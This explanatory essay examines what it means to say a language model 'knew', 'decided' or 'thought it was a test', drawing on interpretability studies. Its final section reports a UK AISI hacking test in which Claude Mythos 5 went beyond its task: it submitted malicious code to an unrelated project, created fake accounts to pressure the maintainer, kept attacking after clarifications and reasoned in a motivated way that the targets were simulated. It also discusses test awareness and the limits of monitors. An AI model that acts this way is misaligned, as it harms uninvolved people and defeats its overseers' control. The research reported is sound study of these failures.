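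Anthropic also used an activation oracle. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced these as language models trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a copy of the model under study with some further training. Researchers run the original model on a text, record the activations at one layer, and insert them into the oracle's input at reserved positions, and the oracle then generates text about them. Anthropic's version takes no question and produces 256 tokens of explanation for each activation. For one token in the triangle problem, the explanation included "the standard answer is 48".

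Oracles are not very reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that they often answer even when their confidence is low, and cites a test in which about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check. "48" is at least specific. A bigger worry is that the oracle could have recognised the problem from the activations and supplied 48 from its own memory, since Anthropic built it from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 itself, which may already have been trained on this problem. Testing an oracle built from a snapshot that had not been trained on the problem would settle this. The attribution graph doesn't have this weakness and supports the same conclusion, so it is reasonable to accept that the network had memorised 48.

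Another feature, for panic and anxiety, was active during answer thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including episodes without thrashing. A feature for frustration was active in some cases of thrashing and in other transcripts where the model was stuck, such as one where every attempt to evaluate an integral I led back to I = I.

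The third feature responds to people admitting a slip, usually in speech or typing, and it was active in many cases of thrashing. This feature is the most relevant to "it knew", because it suggests that the network represented 48 as something it had not meant to write. But the transcript contains many sentences like "I keep writing 48 by accident", and a feature for admitted slips should be active on those no matter who wrote them. It would be better evidence if it were already active on the wrong "48", before the model first objected to that answer.

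### Answer thrashing in later models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, so the panic feature was active in roughly fifteen times as many episodes as contained thrashing.

Anthropic also revised its account of the cause, because it now found thrashing where no label was wrong, for instance on variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of online notes, transcribes two of the examples. In one, the model tries to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and repeatedly produces "UseFieldNameByDefault". In the other, it keeps writing "81.0 mW" when the answer is 405 or 810. Anthropic's broader explanation is that any memorised sequence can intrude, whether or not it is an answer. The model usually recovered,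 but occasionally it gave up and submitted something like an empty list.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the network's representations of emotion over 40 examples of thrashing. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those of "calm" and "content" did the opposite. The timing suggests that these representations respond to the error and not only to the angry text that follows it, but it doesn't show that the model felt outraged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 cautions that such representations both respond to surface wording and drive behaviour.

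That card and several later ones track something similar, which Anthropic calls sustained uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 applies the term to a response in which the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. On one probability problem, Opus 5 changed its mind 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5, with many outbursts in capitals. The model was undecided, since the problem had two defensible answers and it gave reasons for each, though the response looks like thrashing. By contrast, the extracts from Opus 4.6 contain no argument for 48 beyond the faulty first line. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that sustained uncertainty was rarer in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in any earlier model it had measured. It also estimated that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress that model expressed in training.

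A case from June 2026 is closer to thrashing. Anthropic was developing a safeguard that altered Claude Mythos 5's capabilities while it ran, to stop people from using it to build competing models. Early prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model reacted much as Opus 4.6 had. The released version did not increase apparent distress. The prototypes caused these failures by interfering with the network from outside, so a memorised answer may be only one of several causes of this behaviour.

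### Did it know that the answer was 24?

The best evidence that the model knew the answer is its derivation, which is valid and which it repeated. But a valid derivation is weaker evidence than it seems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives examples from a model that solves arithmetic word problems. In one, the model used a wrong number, but a later step multiplied it by zero, so the answer came out right. In another, every step was valid but the answer was wrong.

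The protests add considerable evidence, because merely reproducing the steps of a familiar solution would not lead a model to object to the 48 that followed. To object at the right places, the model has to compare what it has just written with what it worked out earlier.

The final answer is the main evidence against saying that the model knew. A teacher who saw only the boxed answer would conclude that the pupil didn't know the area, and one who also read the line above it would be unsure. The model also left the first 48 uncorrected, with a tick, and later proposed to accept 48. So on the behavioural reading, "it knew" fits most of the reasoning but not all.

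On the internal-state reading, "it knew the answer was 24" is hard to support because all the internal evidence about the answer concerns 48. Researchers would need to find a state that carries 24 and affects the output. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) shows one way to look for such a state. It studied multiple-choice questions on which a user kept pressing the model to change its answer. Sometimes the model's reasoning reached the right option, but the model then gave another. The researchers measured the network's probabilities for the answer letters immediately after the reasoning, and the right letter was ahead in 84% of these cases. If 24 were ahead of 48 at the same point in the triangle problem, that would strongly support "it knew".

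Whether the sentence is true also depends on what "it" refers to. The Assistant, as a character, insists that the answer is 24, so the character clearly knows it. The network, however, apparently had 48 as its answer when it read the problem, and reached 24 only by working through the algebra in writing. For the network, "it had worked out that the answer was 24" is therefore more accurate than "it knew", which suggests that it had the answer all along.

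Saying that one process inside the network knew the answer and another overrode it stretches the word "knew" too far, because the process that multiplies −12 by −2 knows no more about the triangle than a pocket calculator would. Knowing the area involves being able to use it, and one could test this by interrupting the model's protests to ask for half the area. An answer of 12 would mean the model is using 24 as the area, while an answer of 24 would mean it is using 48.

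### Weakness of will and slips of the tongue

Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about the case, and one instance described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". The forum post *Claude Opus 4.6 is Driven* quotes another instance, which wrote that the model "gets overridden by a memorized wrong [answer]". Both instances were commenting on a transcript from a different run, so their descriptions are interpretations, not memories.

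The first description sounds like what philosophers call weakness of will. Someone is weak-willed when they judge one action to be best, are free to do it, and intentionally do something else, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking it would be better not to. Opus 4.6 likewise wrote that the answer was 24 and then gave 48, and at one point it wrote beforehand that it would do this.

But the smoker wants the cigarette, and nothing in the extracts suggests that the model wanted to write 48. The reward was not a temptation either, because it had changed the network after earlier attempts, and the model could write 48 in this one without representing any reward. The smoker could also have chosen not to smoke, whereas someone who is "unable to act" on their judgement is under a compulsion, which is a different condition and usually excuses them more.

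A slip of the tongue is a closer match, because the speaker means one word, says another, and often notices at once. The closest kind of slip comes from habit, such as writing last year's date in January. Repeatedly rewarding 48 could plausibly create something like a habit. But a person who has just crossed out the wrong year will usually get it right the second time, because paying attention helps, whereas Opus 4.6 wrote about the error at length and then made it again.

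The comparison also fails at the point where the slip would happen. A person's slip comes between choosing a word and saying it. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the random draw of a token, but bad luck is a poor explanation here. If the network had given 48 a probability of 5% each time, five wrong answers in a row would occur about once in three million attempts, and thrashing was about a thousand times more common than that. The network itself must have made 48 likely. If it also "meant" 24, that must be a fact about an earlier stage of its computation.

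### What three explanations predict

People could explain the case in at least three ways. "It knew but could not say it" means that the network had settled on 24 but something stopped it from writing that answer. "Two processes competed" means that recall promoted 48, calculation promoted 24, and the stronger process determined the output at each point. "48 was over-rewarded" describes only how the network was trained. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three changes.

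| Change | It knew but could not say it | Two processes competed | 48 was over-rewarded | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the label and repeat the training | No clear prediction, since it doesn't say what caused the block | Recall and calculation both favour 24, so thrashing stops | 48 becomes rare and thrashing stops | No |
| Change the numbers so that the answer is 30 | The model works out 30, but may or may not be able to write it | 48 still intrudes when the problem looks familiar, and less as it looks less so | 48 persists only if training attached it to the type of problem and not to the exact text | Not on this problem |
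| Suppress the "say 48" feature | The model writes 24 in every run | The more the researcher suppresses the feature, the more often the model writes 24 | No prediction | No |

Over-rewarding is the best established of the three, since Anthropic knows that the label was wrong. But the link between wrong labels and thrashing is only a correlation, and the variable names in Mythos Preview show that thrashing can occur without a wrong label. Over-rewarding also doesn't explain the protests, because a model that had only learned to answer 48 would write 48 without protesting.

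Competition between processes does explain them, and Anthropic found a clear example elsewhere in Opus 4.6. A software tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. An attribution graph showed one mechanism reading the tool's result and promoting an answer ending in 92. A second mechanism, which determined what the model reported, drew on an answer the network had computed while reading the question and promoted one ending in 91. For the triangle, Anthropic describes only the mechanism behind 48, so the other half of the competition is an inference. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that this half could be visible too. In a run where a different model wrongly answered 3, some of its later layers were still promoting the memorised right answer, 4.

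*ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes still gave the original answer. This was more common with older problem sets, which are more likely to have appeared in training data. One model correctly derived the new answer, −1, objected that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then "computed" the old answer, 20, as 100 − |−1|, which is 99. So a model can give a memorised answer even when the question has changed, as the competition account predicts. But this model argued for the old answer, whereas Opus 4.6 protested against the answer it wrote.

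"It knew but could not say it" claims more than that two answers were competing, because it treats 24 as the model's real answer and 48 as interference. Suppressing the feature by degrees would help to decide between these two accounts. If even slight suppression produced 24 every time, with no further objections, that would favour the view that something had blocked 24. If the model instead wrote 24 in some runs and 48 without objection in others, then neither number was its real answer, and the objections came from runs in which the two were about equally strong.

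## “It decided”: a rhyme chosen before the line is written

Opus 4.6 wrote 48 again and again, but few people would say that it decided to, because it objected each time. People more naturally say "decided" when an output looks planned. A commenter on Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about what goes on inside Claude, wrote that in rhyming verse Claude "decides on the word that the line should end with" and then works out a sentence that leads to that word.

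"Decided" means more than "did". A man who walks into the road while reading his phone hasn't decided to cross. If he had, then before stepping out he would have settled on crossing rather than an alternative, such as waiting at the kerb. That choice would have guided what he did next, such as looking for a gap in the traffic. He could also have responded to reasons, so a shout about a bus could have kept him on the pavement.

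In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention, or having settled on something, as a commitment to a plan rather than a strong desire. Suppose that on Monday Nadia forms an intention to take the train to Leeds on Friday. She stops weighing the train against the car, has to work out how to get a ticket, and turns down a lunch in London that day. If she merely wanted to go to Leeds, she wouldn't have to do any of this, because she could want the lunch as well. Her plan can leave out details such as which seat to take, and she should reconsider it if the line floods. Similarly, a poet who has settled on "rabbit" should choose words that lead up to it, avoid words that don't, and give it up on noticing that it doesn't rhyme.

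### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for words that fit it. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

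When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce the word "like" by promoting features for comparisons. In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" and originally continued with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

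This is good evidence that an alternative was open, since the network had a second candidate ready and used it when the first was unavailable. There is even better evidence that the candidate guided the line, because changing the candidate changed earlier words as well as the last one.

It is less clear that the model had settled on "rabbit" before the line began. "Habit" was active too, so the features may have been a shortlist, with "rabbit" ahead but not chosen until the word "like" made "habit" awkward. Sampling the second line many times can distinguish these possibilities. The activations at the line break are the same every time, so any variety in the endings must come from the random draws after it. If nearly every line ends in "rabbit", the model had settled on it at the break, whereas if a third end in "habit", it had not.

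The evidence that the plan responded to reasons is mixed. The sound of the first line determined the candidate words, so the plan did respond to the most obvious reason for choosing a word in a couplet. But when "green" was injected, the model wrote towards it even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". A poet would have noticed and reconsidered. The injection may have overpowered a check that normally works. Such a check may also explain some of the 30% of cases where the line didn't end with the injected word, but so could weak steering.

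Even what the model planned is a little uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues list the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare" among the successes for "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal rather than the word.

As a general claim about Claude, the commenter's sentence goes too far. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed the others or because the model doesn't always plan. In other models, information about the rhyme can be present without having any effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes to recover the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, more reliably in the larger ones. But when they copied activations from one run into another, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on that information. For the other models, "it had decided on the rhyme"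 would be false on the internal-state reading, although a probe could have predicted the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across a range of models, points out that limited planning is enough to write a rhyming line.

### When a random draw picks the answer

In the couplet, the network's computation put "rabbit" ahead, but sometimes the choice comes from the random draw. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I repaint the kitchen before I sell my house?" The network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" a probability of 0.45. The software draws "Yes", and the rest of the reply explains that fresh paint looks good in photographs and costs little. If the software had drawn "No", the reply would have explained that buyers prefer to choose their own colours.

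Both answers were possible, and the first word guided everything after it. But the network had not settled on either answer before it produced that word. A random number determined that the word was "Yes", and no fact about kitchens could have influenced that number. The network therefore didn't decide on "Yes", though it did make "Yes" slightly more likely.

People sometimes use randomness to decide, as when they toss a coin. But a person first decides to toss the coin, usually because the options seem equally good, and she can ignore the result if she dislikes it. In the chatbot's case, the company chose to draw at random. The network can still contradict the first word afterwards, as Haiku did after denying that 3 + 5 = 8, but here it defends that word.

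Once "Yes" is in the text, the reply begins to look more like carrying out a plan. The network selects arguments for repainting and leaves out arguments against it, much as Nadia turns down the lunch. But the commitment began by accident. An actor who says the wrong line didn't decide to say it, but may well have decided to improvise the rest of the scene around it.

The draw also limits how far a reason can explain an answer. In a hundred new conversations, about 45 replies would be "No", with an equally fluent defense. "It said yes because fresh paint looks good in photographs" may help explain why "Yes" had a probability of 0.55 and not 0.2, but not why this user got "Yes" when the next one got "No".

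Now suppose the probability of "Yes" was 0.99. The draw hardly matters, because the network had almost fixed the answer beforehand, and "It decided on yes" is much closer to the truth. But a habit can also produce a high probability, so we need to test whether the probability responds to reasons by changing the question. The probability of "Yes" should fall sharply if the seller adds that the buyer is going to demolish the house, but stay the same if he adds that his name is Tom. If it is 0.99 in all three cases, the model just has a habit of agreeing.

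At the lowest temperature, an observer who sees only the replies can't tell the two situations apart, because the answer is "Yes" every time in both.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

The probability of the first word shows how nearly settled an answer is, but not what settled it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose method sometimes reveals what settled an answer. They call this method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. From this they derived a pattern for each token in the vocabulary that tends to make the model produce that token sooner or later. The method refines the logit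 lens and gives readable results in earlier layers.

Only about 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Some neuroscientists believe the brain has a "global workspace", a small store of information that many processes can use and that a person can put into words. The researchers compare the patterns to this workspace but take no position on whether the model feels anything.

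The study includes a couplet of its own. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The replacement also changed the word before the rhyme, as the earlier one had changed the words before "rabbit". Unlike "green", the new word rhymes, though this is a single example.

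Another experiment tests more directly whether the model decides for a reason. The researchers showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They told it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. After a happy outcome, the lens showed words like "repeat", and the model answered A. After a sad one, the lens showed words like "switch", and the model answered B. Swapping these patterns between the two prompts reversed both answers. On the internal-state reading, "It decided to switch because the last choice turned out badly" is well supported, because the outcome determined which strategy the network represented, and that strategy determined the letter. However, the prompt named both strategies, so the model only had to select one.

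A representation can also be present without causing what the model does. The researchers gave the model eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and replaced the pattern for each passage's language with the pattern for another language. With "French" in place of "Spanish", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts for the continuation task about as often as in those for the other tasks. Someone who saw it there and wrote "it chose Spanish because it had identified the language" would have picked the wrong state, because other activity in the network carried the information.

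In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), its summary of the study, Anthropic concludes that it can now distinguish the decisions Claude makes deliberately from those that happen automatically. The distinction is useful, but "deliberately" is a strong word for it. The researchers note that what counts as automatic by their test only partly matches what is automatic in people. The lens also finds only concepts that a single token can name, so a choice that needs a phrase to describe it, such as "agree now but raise the cost later", could be missing from the readout and look automatic for that reason alone.

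### Choices that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they may make some decisions before the reasoning starts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on a simple choice, whether to call a tool or reply without one. They trained probes on the activations of two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case in which the model went on to call a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time, for both models and on both sets of test questions. Its prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

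The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. Steering at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Steering with a pattern from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool didn't match the request, then wrote that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

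Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar results with yes/no questions. They tested five small models on four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Their probes could usually predict a model's answer before its reasoning began. When they steered one model towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the new answer.

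A choice can be predictable before anyone has made it, so an early prediction does not by itself show that these models decide first and make up their reasons afterwards. A waiter who knows that a customer is vegetarian can predict, before she opens the menu, that she won't order the steak. Similarly, a probe may detect the reason for a choice rather than the choice itself. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer in context, rather than a stored answer. It would help to know how well a person could predict the tool calls from the requests alone. If the person did as well as the probe, the early signal might show only that most of the requests were easy.

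The steering results don't settle the matter either, because both teams kept steering while the model wrote. The steering may have directly influenced the reasoning and the final answer rather than changed a choice the model had already made. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Steering only before the reasoning starts would be an even more direct test.

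Other evidence suggests that the reasoning makes a difference. Cox and colleagues' probes were much weaker on logic puzzles, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most (from about 65% to 90% for Gemma 2 9B). Esakkiraja and colleagues found that on one test, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call reversed 62% of its choices when it reasoned in writing but only 29% when it didn't. The gap suggests that the reasoning affected the choice, although a longer text also gives steering more chances to work.

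On questions about anachronisms, a probe could predict the models' answers in advance almost perfectly. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Bratman would expect an intention to change in response to good reasons, but misleading reasoning was often enough to change these answers. "It was leaning towards yes" therefore describes the model's early state better than "it had decided".

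### What “because” adds

Someone who says "It decided because no tool could play music" claims both that the model decided and that the missing tool was its reason. The steered examples show that a model can write a fluent reason that is wrong about the cause, which in these cases was the researchers' intervention. In one of the tests on Qwen3-4B, two other language models classified the altered reasoning. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had produced a tool call, and in 53 of them Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or wishes of the user to justify the call.

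This doesn't show that written reasons are usually false when nobody is steering. In the ordinary "Baby Shark" run, the missing tool may have led the network to favor declining before it wrote anything. A chess player can see at once that a move loses the queen and explain why only afterwards, and the explanation is still correct. A stated reason is correct if the choice would have changed without it. A researcher could add a tool that plays songs and see whether the model calls it. If it does, the missing tool was a reason for declining, regardless of when the model settled on doing so.

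That test applies to one explanation at a time. In the two studies, steering worked only on models with nine billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how often the written reasons of current models would pass. Cox and colleagues also tried one model trained specifically to reason before answering, and their steering rarely changed its answers.

### Deciding and stable dispositions

A person's decision usually has to fit their other plans and wishes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs, desires and intentions. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously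 played the responder. This might be strategy or just an effect of what was already in the text.

Coding agents are stronger evidence. They break a goal into smaller ones, often write a list of steps, follow it, and revise it when a test fails. This is closer to what Bratman describes than the couplet is, because each step has to fit the others and the agent reconsiders the plan when it has a reason to.

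Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. They note that users set the agents' goals and that each session starts without memory of the last. The first point is weak, since an assistant who books a flight at a manager's request still decides which flight to book. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can change what a model does. That would undermine "decided" in particular, since the wording of a request is seldom a reason to choose differently. If the network gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for "Should I repaint the kitchen?" and 0.3 for "Is it worth repainting the kitchen?", the 0.99 would mostly be due to the wording of the question.

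Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that the varied behaviour may serve a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, though this would be hard to test because almost any answer might please somebody. The other, familiar from Goldstein's argument about belief, is that each conversation may be a separate agent. This is enough for many uses of "decided", because a commitment only has to last as long as its plan. For a coding agent that may be hundreds of steps, and for "rabbit" it was seven words. A claim like "Claude has decided that it dislikes puns" needs much more, because the same preference would have to return in new conversations and under different wordings. They leave open whether models are that stable, and propose testing whether a model's strategy in a game survives changes to the prompt.

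## “It thought it was a test”: the UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

An agent should abandon a plan when it has a good reason to, even after following the plan for hundreds of steps. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, persisted with a plan to attack a software project whose developers had nothing to do with the model's task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well the model could hack. The model had to break into a small practice network and find a hidden item, the "flag". UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what models can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real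 people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to the unrelated project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model referred to the developers as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. This suggests that the model attacked them because it thought this was a test. When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure "to what extent [the model] believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

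### What the explanation predicts

Mythos 5 was in a test, so if it thought so, it was right. If it also believed, falsely, that the developers were part of the test, that would help to explain the attack.

If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should make the model attack less. Suppose an actor is about to fire a gun at a colleague because he thinks it's a prop. If someone tells him it's loaded, he should put it down. If he fires anyway, he may not have believed the warning, or "he thought it was a prop" may never have been the real explanation.

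Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this prediction for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A network can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers made such a summary at the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence, such as a developer's account being older than the exercise. Others simply stated, for instance, that the developers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

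They then let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the results of its commands, so the model could not harm anyone. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, or 225 runs per model.

With all 16 clarifications in place, the attack rate didn't fall, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. A model that continued only 88% of the time would have about a 4% chance of doing that, so the true rate is probably very high. However, "continued" includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one.

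The researchers also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack the developers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. That is worrying for anyone who runs agents, although such an order would normally come from the user or the developer, not from a summary. The model stopped in the other 22 runs, which shows that it was using the summary and wasn't simply overlooking what the researchers had added. It changed its behaviour in response to an explicit order, but not in response to the facts that justified the order.

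In separate runs, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the attack. After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm real people and was out of scope. Summaries that led to this answer also led to an attack when the model resumed its work. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked under the same conditions. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answer and action was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

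### Before and after the attack begins

Anthropic ran its own replays of the incident from several points in the transcript. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results, which are less one-sided than AISI's.

| Replays by | Starting point | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About to submit the code | Added 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 runs |
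| AISI | About to submit the code | Added 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Early | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of runs |
| Anthropic | Early | Made its earlier reasoning note that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% of runs |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% of runs |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Made the transcript show that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% of runs |

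The prediction therefore seems to hold before the attack begins but not once it is under way. AISI's replays began after the model had made a first hostile approach to the project, so the two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic suggests that the attack has a kind of "momentum".

The momentum may have a mundane cause. By the middle of the attack, most of the text the network has to continue consists of steps towards it. AISI's summary also kept a ranked list of next steps that began with the attack, even when it came with clarifications that the attack would not lead to the flag. A useful further test would be to delete the list and keep the clarifications. If the attack rate then fell, the written plan was causing much of the behaviour that people attribute to a belief.

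Anthropic's early replays are also ambiguous evidence for the belief. The added remark corrected a possible false belief, but it also raised the subject of harm. If the model had not been considering harm, the remark could have worked just by mentioning it. A researcher could separate the two effects by adding only that the developers were real people, not that the attack might hurt them.

In AISI's replays, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. For the other runs, "it didn't consider whether anyone would be hurt" fits the evidence better than "it thought it was a test", because not considering harm is different from concluding that there will be none.

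### Three explanations that remain

The replays refute the simplest version of the explanation, that the model believed what it was told about the developers and acted on that belief. At least three other versions remain possible.

The model may not have believed the clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues had models investigate whether the maintainer was real before answering, Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly said the maintainer was real. In another experiment, they put all 16 clarifications in the summary and questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of its attack. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. A sceptical model would have been partly right, since the replays were simulated. But only 9% of runs included reasoning by Mythos 5 about whether its tool results were simulated.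 Disbelief also doesn't explain why, when asked at the start, it usually answered that real people would be harmed.

Another explanation is that the model did take the developers to be real but did the same thing anyway, as people drive too fast while knowing it is dangerous. AISI's larger evaluation gives this some support. It put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and a tempting target outside that task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, although it stated in its reasoning more often that the online services were real than that they were simulated. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5, which went as far as delivery in only 1% of runs, mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

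The model's beliefs may also have varied with context. It may have represented the maintainer as real when a question made this relevant, but not when its task was to find the flag. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives such instability as one reason beliefs are hard to attribute to language models. Here a single added question changed what the model appeared to believe. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person also suggests that it might, so the question is not a neutral measurement.

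One could test the last two explanations against each other by leaving the model's answer in the text and letting it return to work. If Mythos 5 writes that the attack would harm a real person and then stops, the network could use this information, but the task had not brought it up. If it writes this and attacks anyway, it had the belief, but the belief did not affect what it did. Variation with context accounts for more of the results than either of the other explanations, but it implies that the model had no single belief about the developers throughout the run, so whether "it thought it was a test" has no simple answer.

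### Mistakes that favour the task

When Mythos 5 did say that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each occurred. In 90% of answers, the model cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. In 17% it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. That follows only if the exercise had authorised the attack.

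All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they became more frequent as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the increase. The researchers had Opus 5 review what the model had found in 25 runs. It classified the findings as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one, and neither in six.

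The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to reach whichever conclusion would let it complete its task acceptably. If they are right, the popular explanation that the model attacked because it had concluded the target was simulated reverses cause and effect.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out a general tendency to call things simulated. The maintainer was real, so any argument for the wrong conclusion had to be an argument that the maintainer was simulated, and a model with that tendency would produce the same pattern. A task where "it's real" is the convenient conclusion would distinguish the two explanations. For example, an agent might have to clear a queue of refund requests but be allowed to issue refunds only to real customers, not to test accounts. A motivated reasoner should then find bad reasons to call a test account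 a real customer, while a model that tends to call things simulated should still call real customers test accounts.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, but they acknowledge that they don't have enough information about the training to establish this.

### When suspecting a test improves behaviour

People also say "it thought it was a test" to explain why a model behaved well, meaning that it suspected someone was checking its conduct rather than its hacking ability. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), a possibility Mythos 5 raised in 2% of runs. The improvement may therefore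 be due to better conduct, a better ability to spot tests, or both.

The two uses of the sentence lead to opposite predictions. A model that attacks because it thinks its targets are simulated should attack less if it is convinced they are real, whereas a model that refrains because it thinks someone is checking its conduct should attack more if it is convinced nobody is checking. A monitor that only counts how often models mention tests would not distinguish these two cases.

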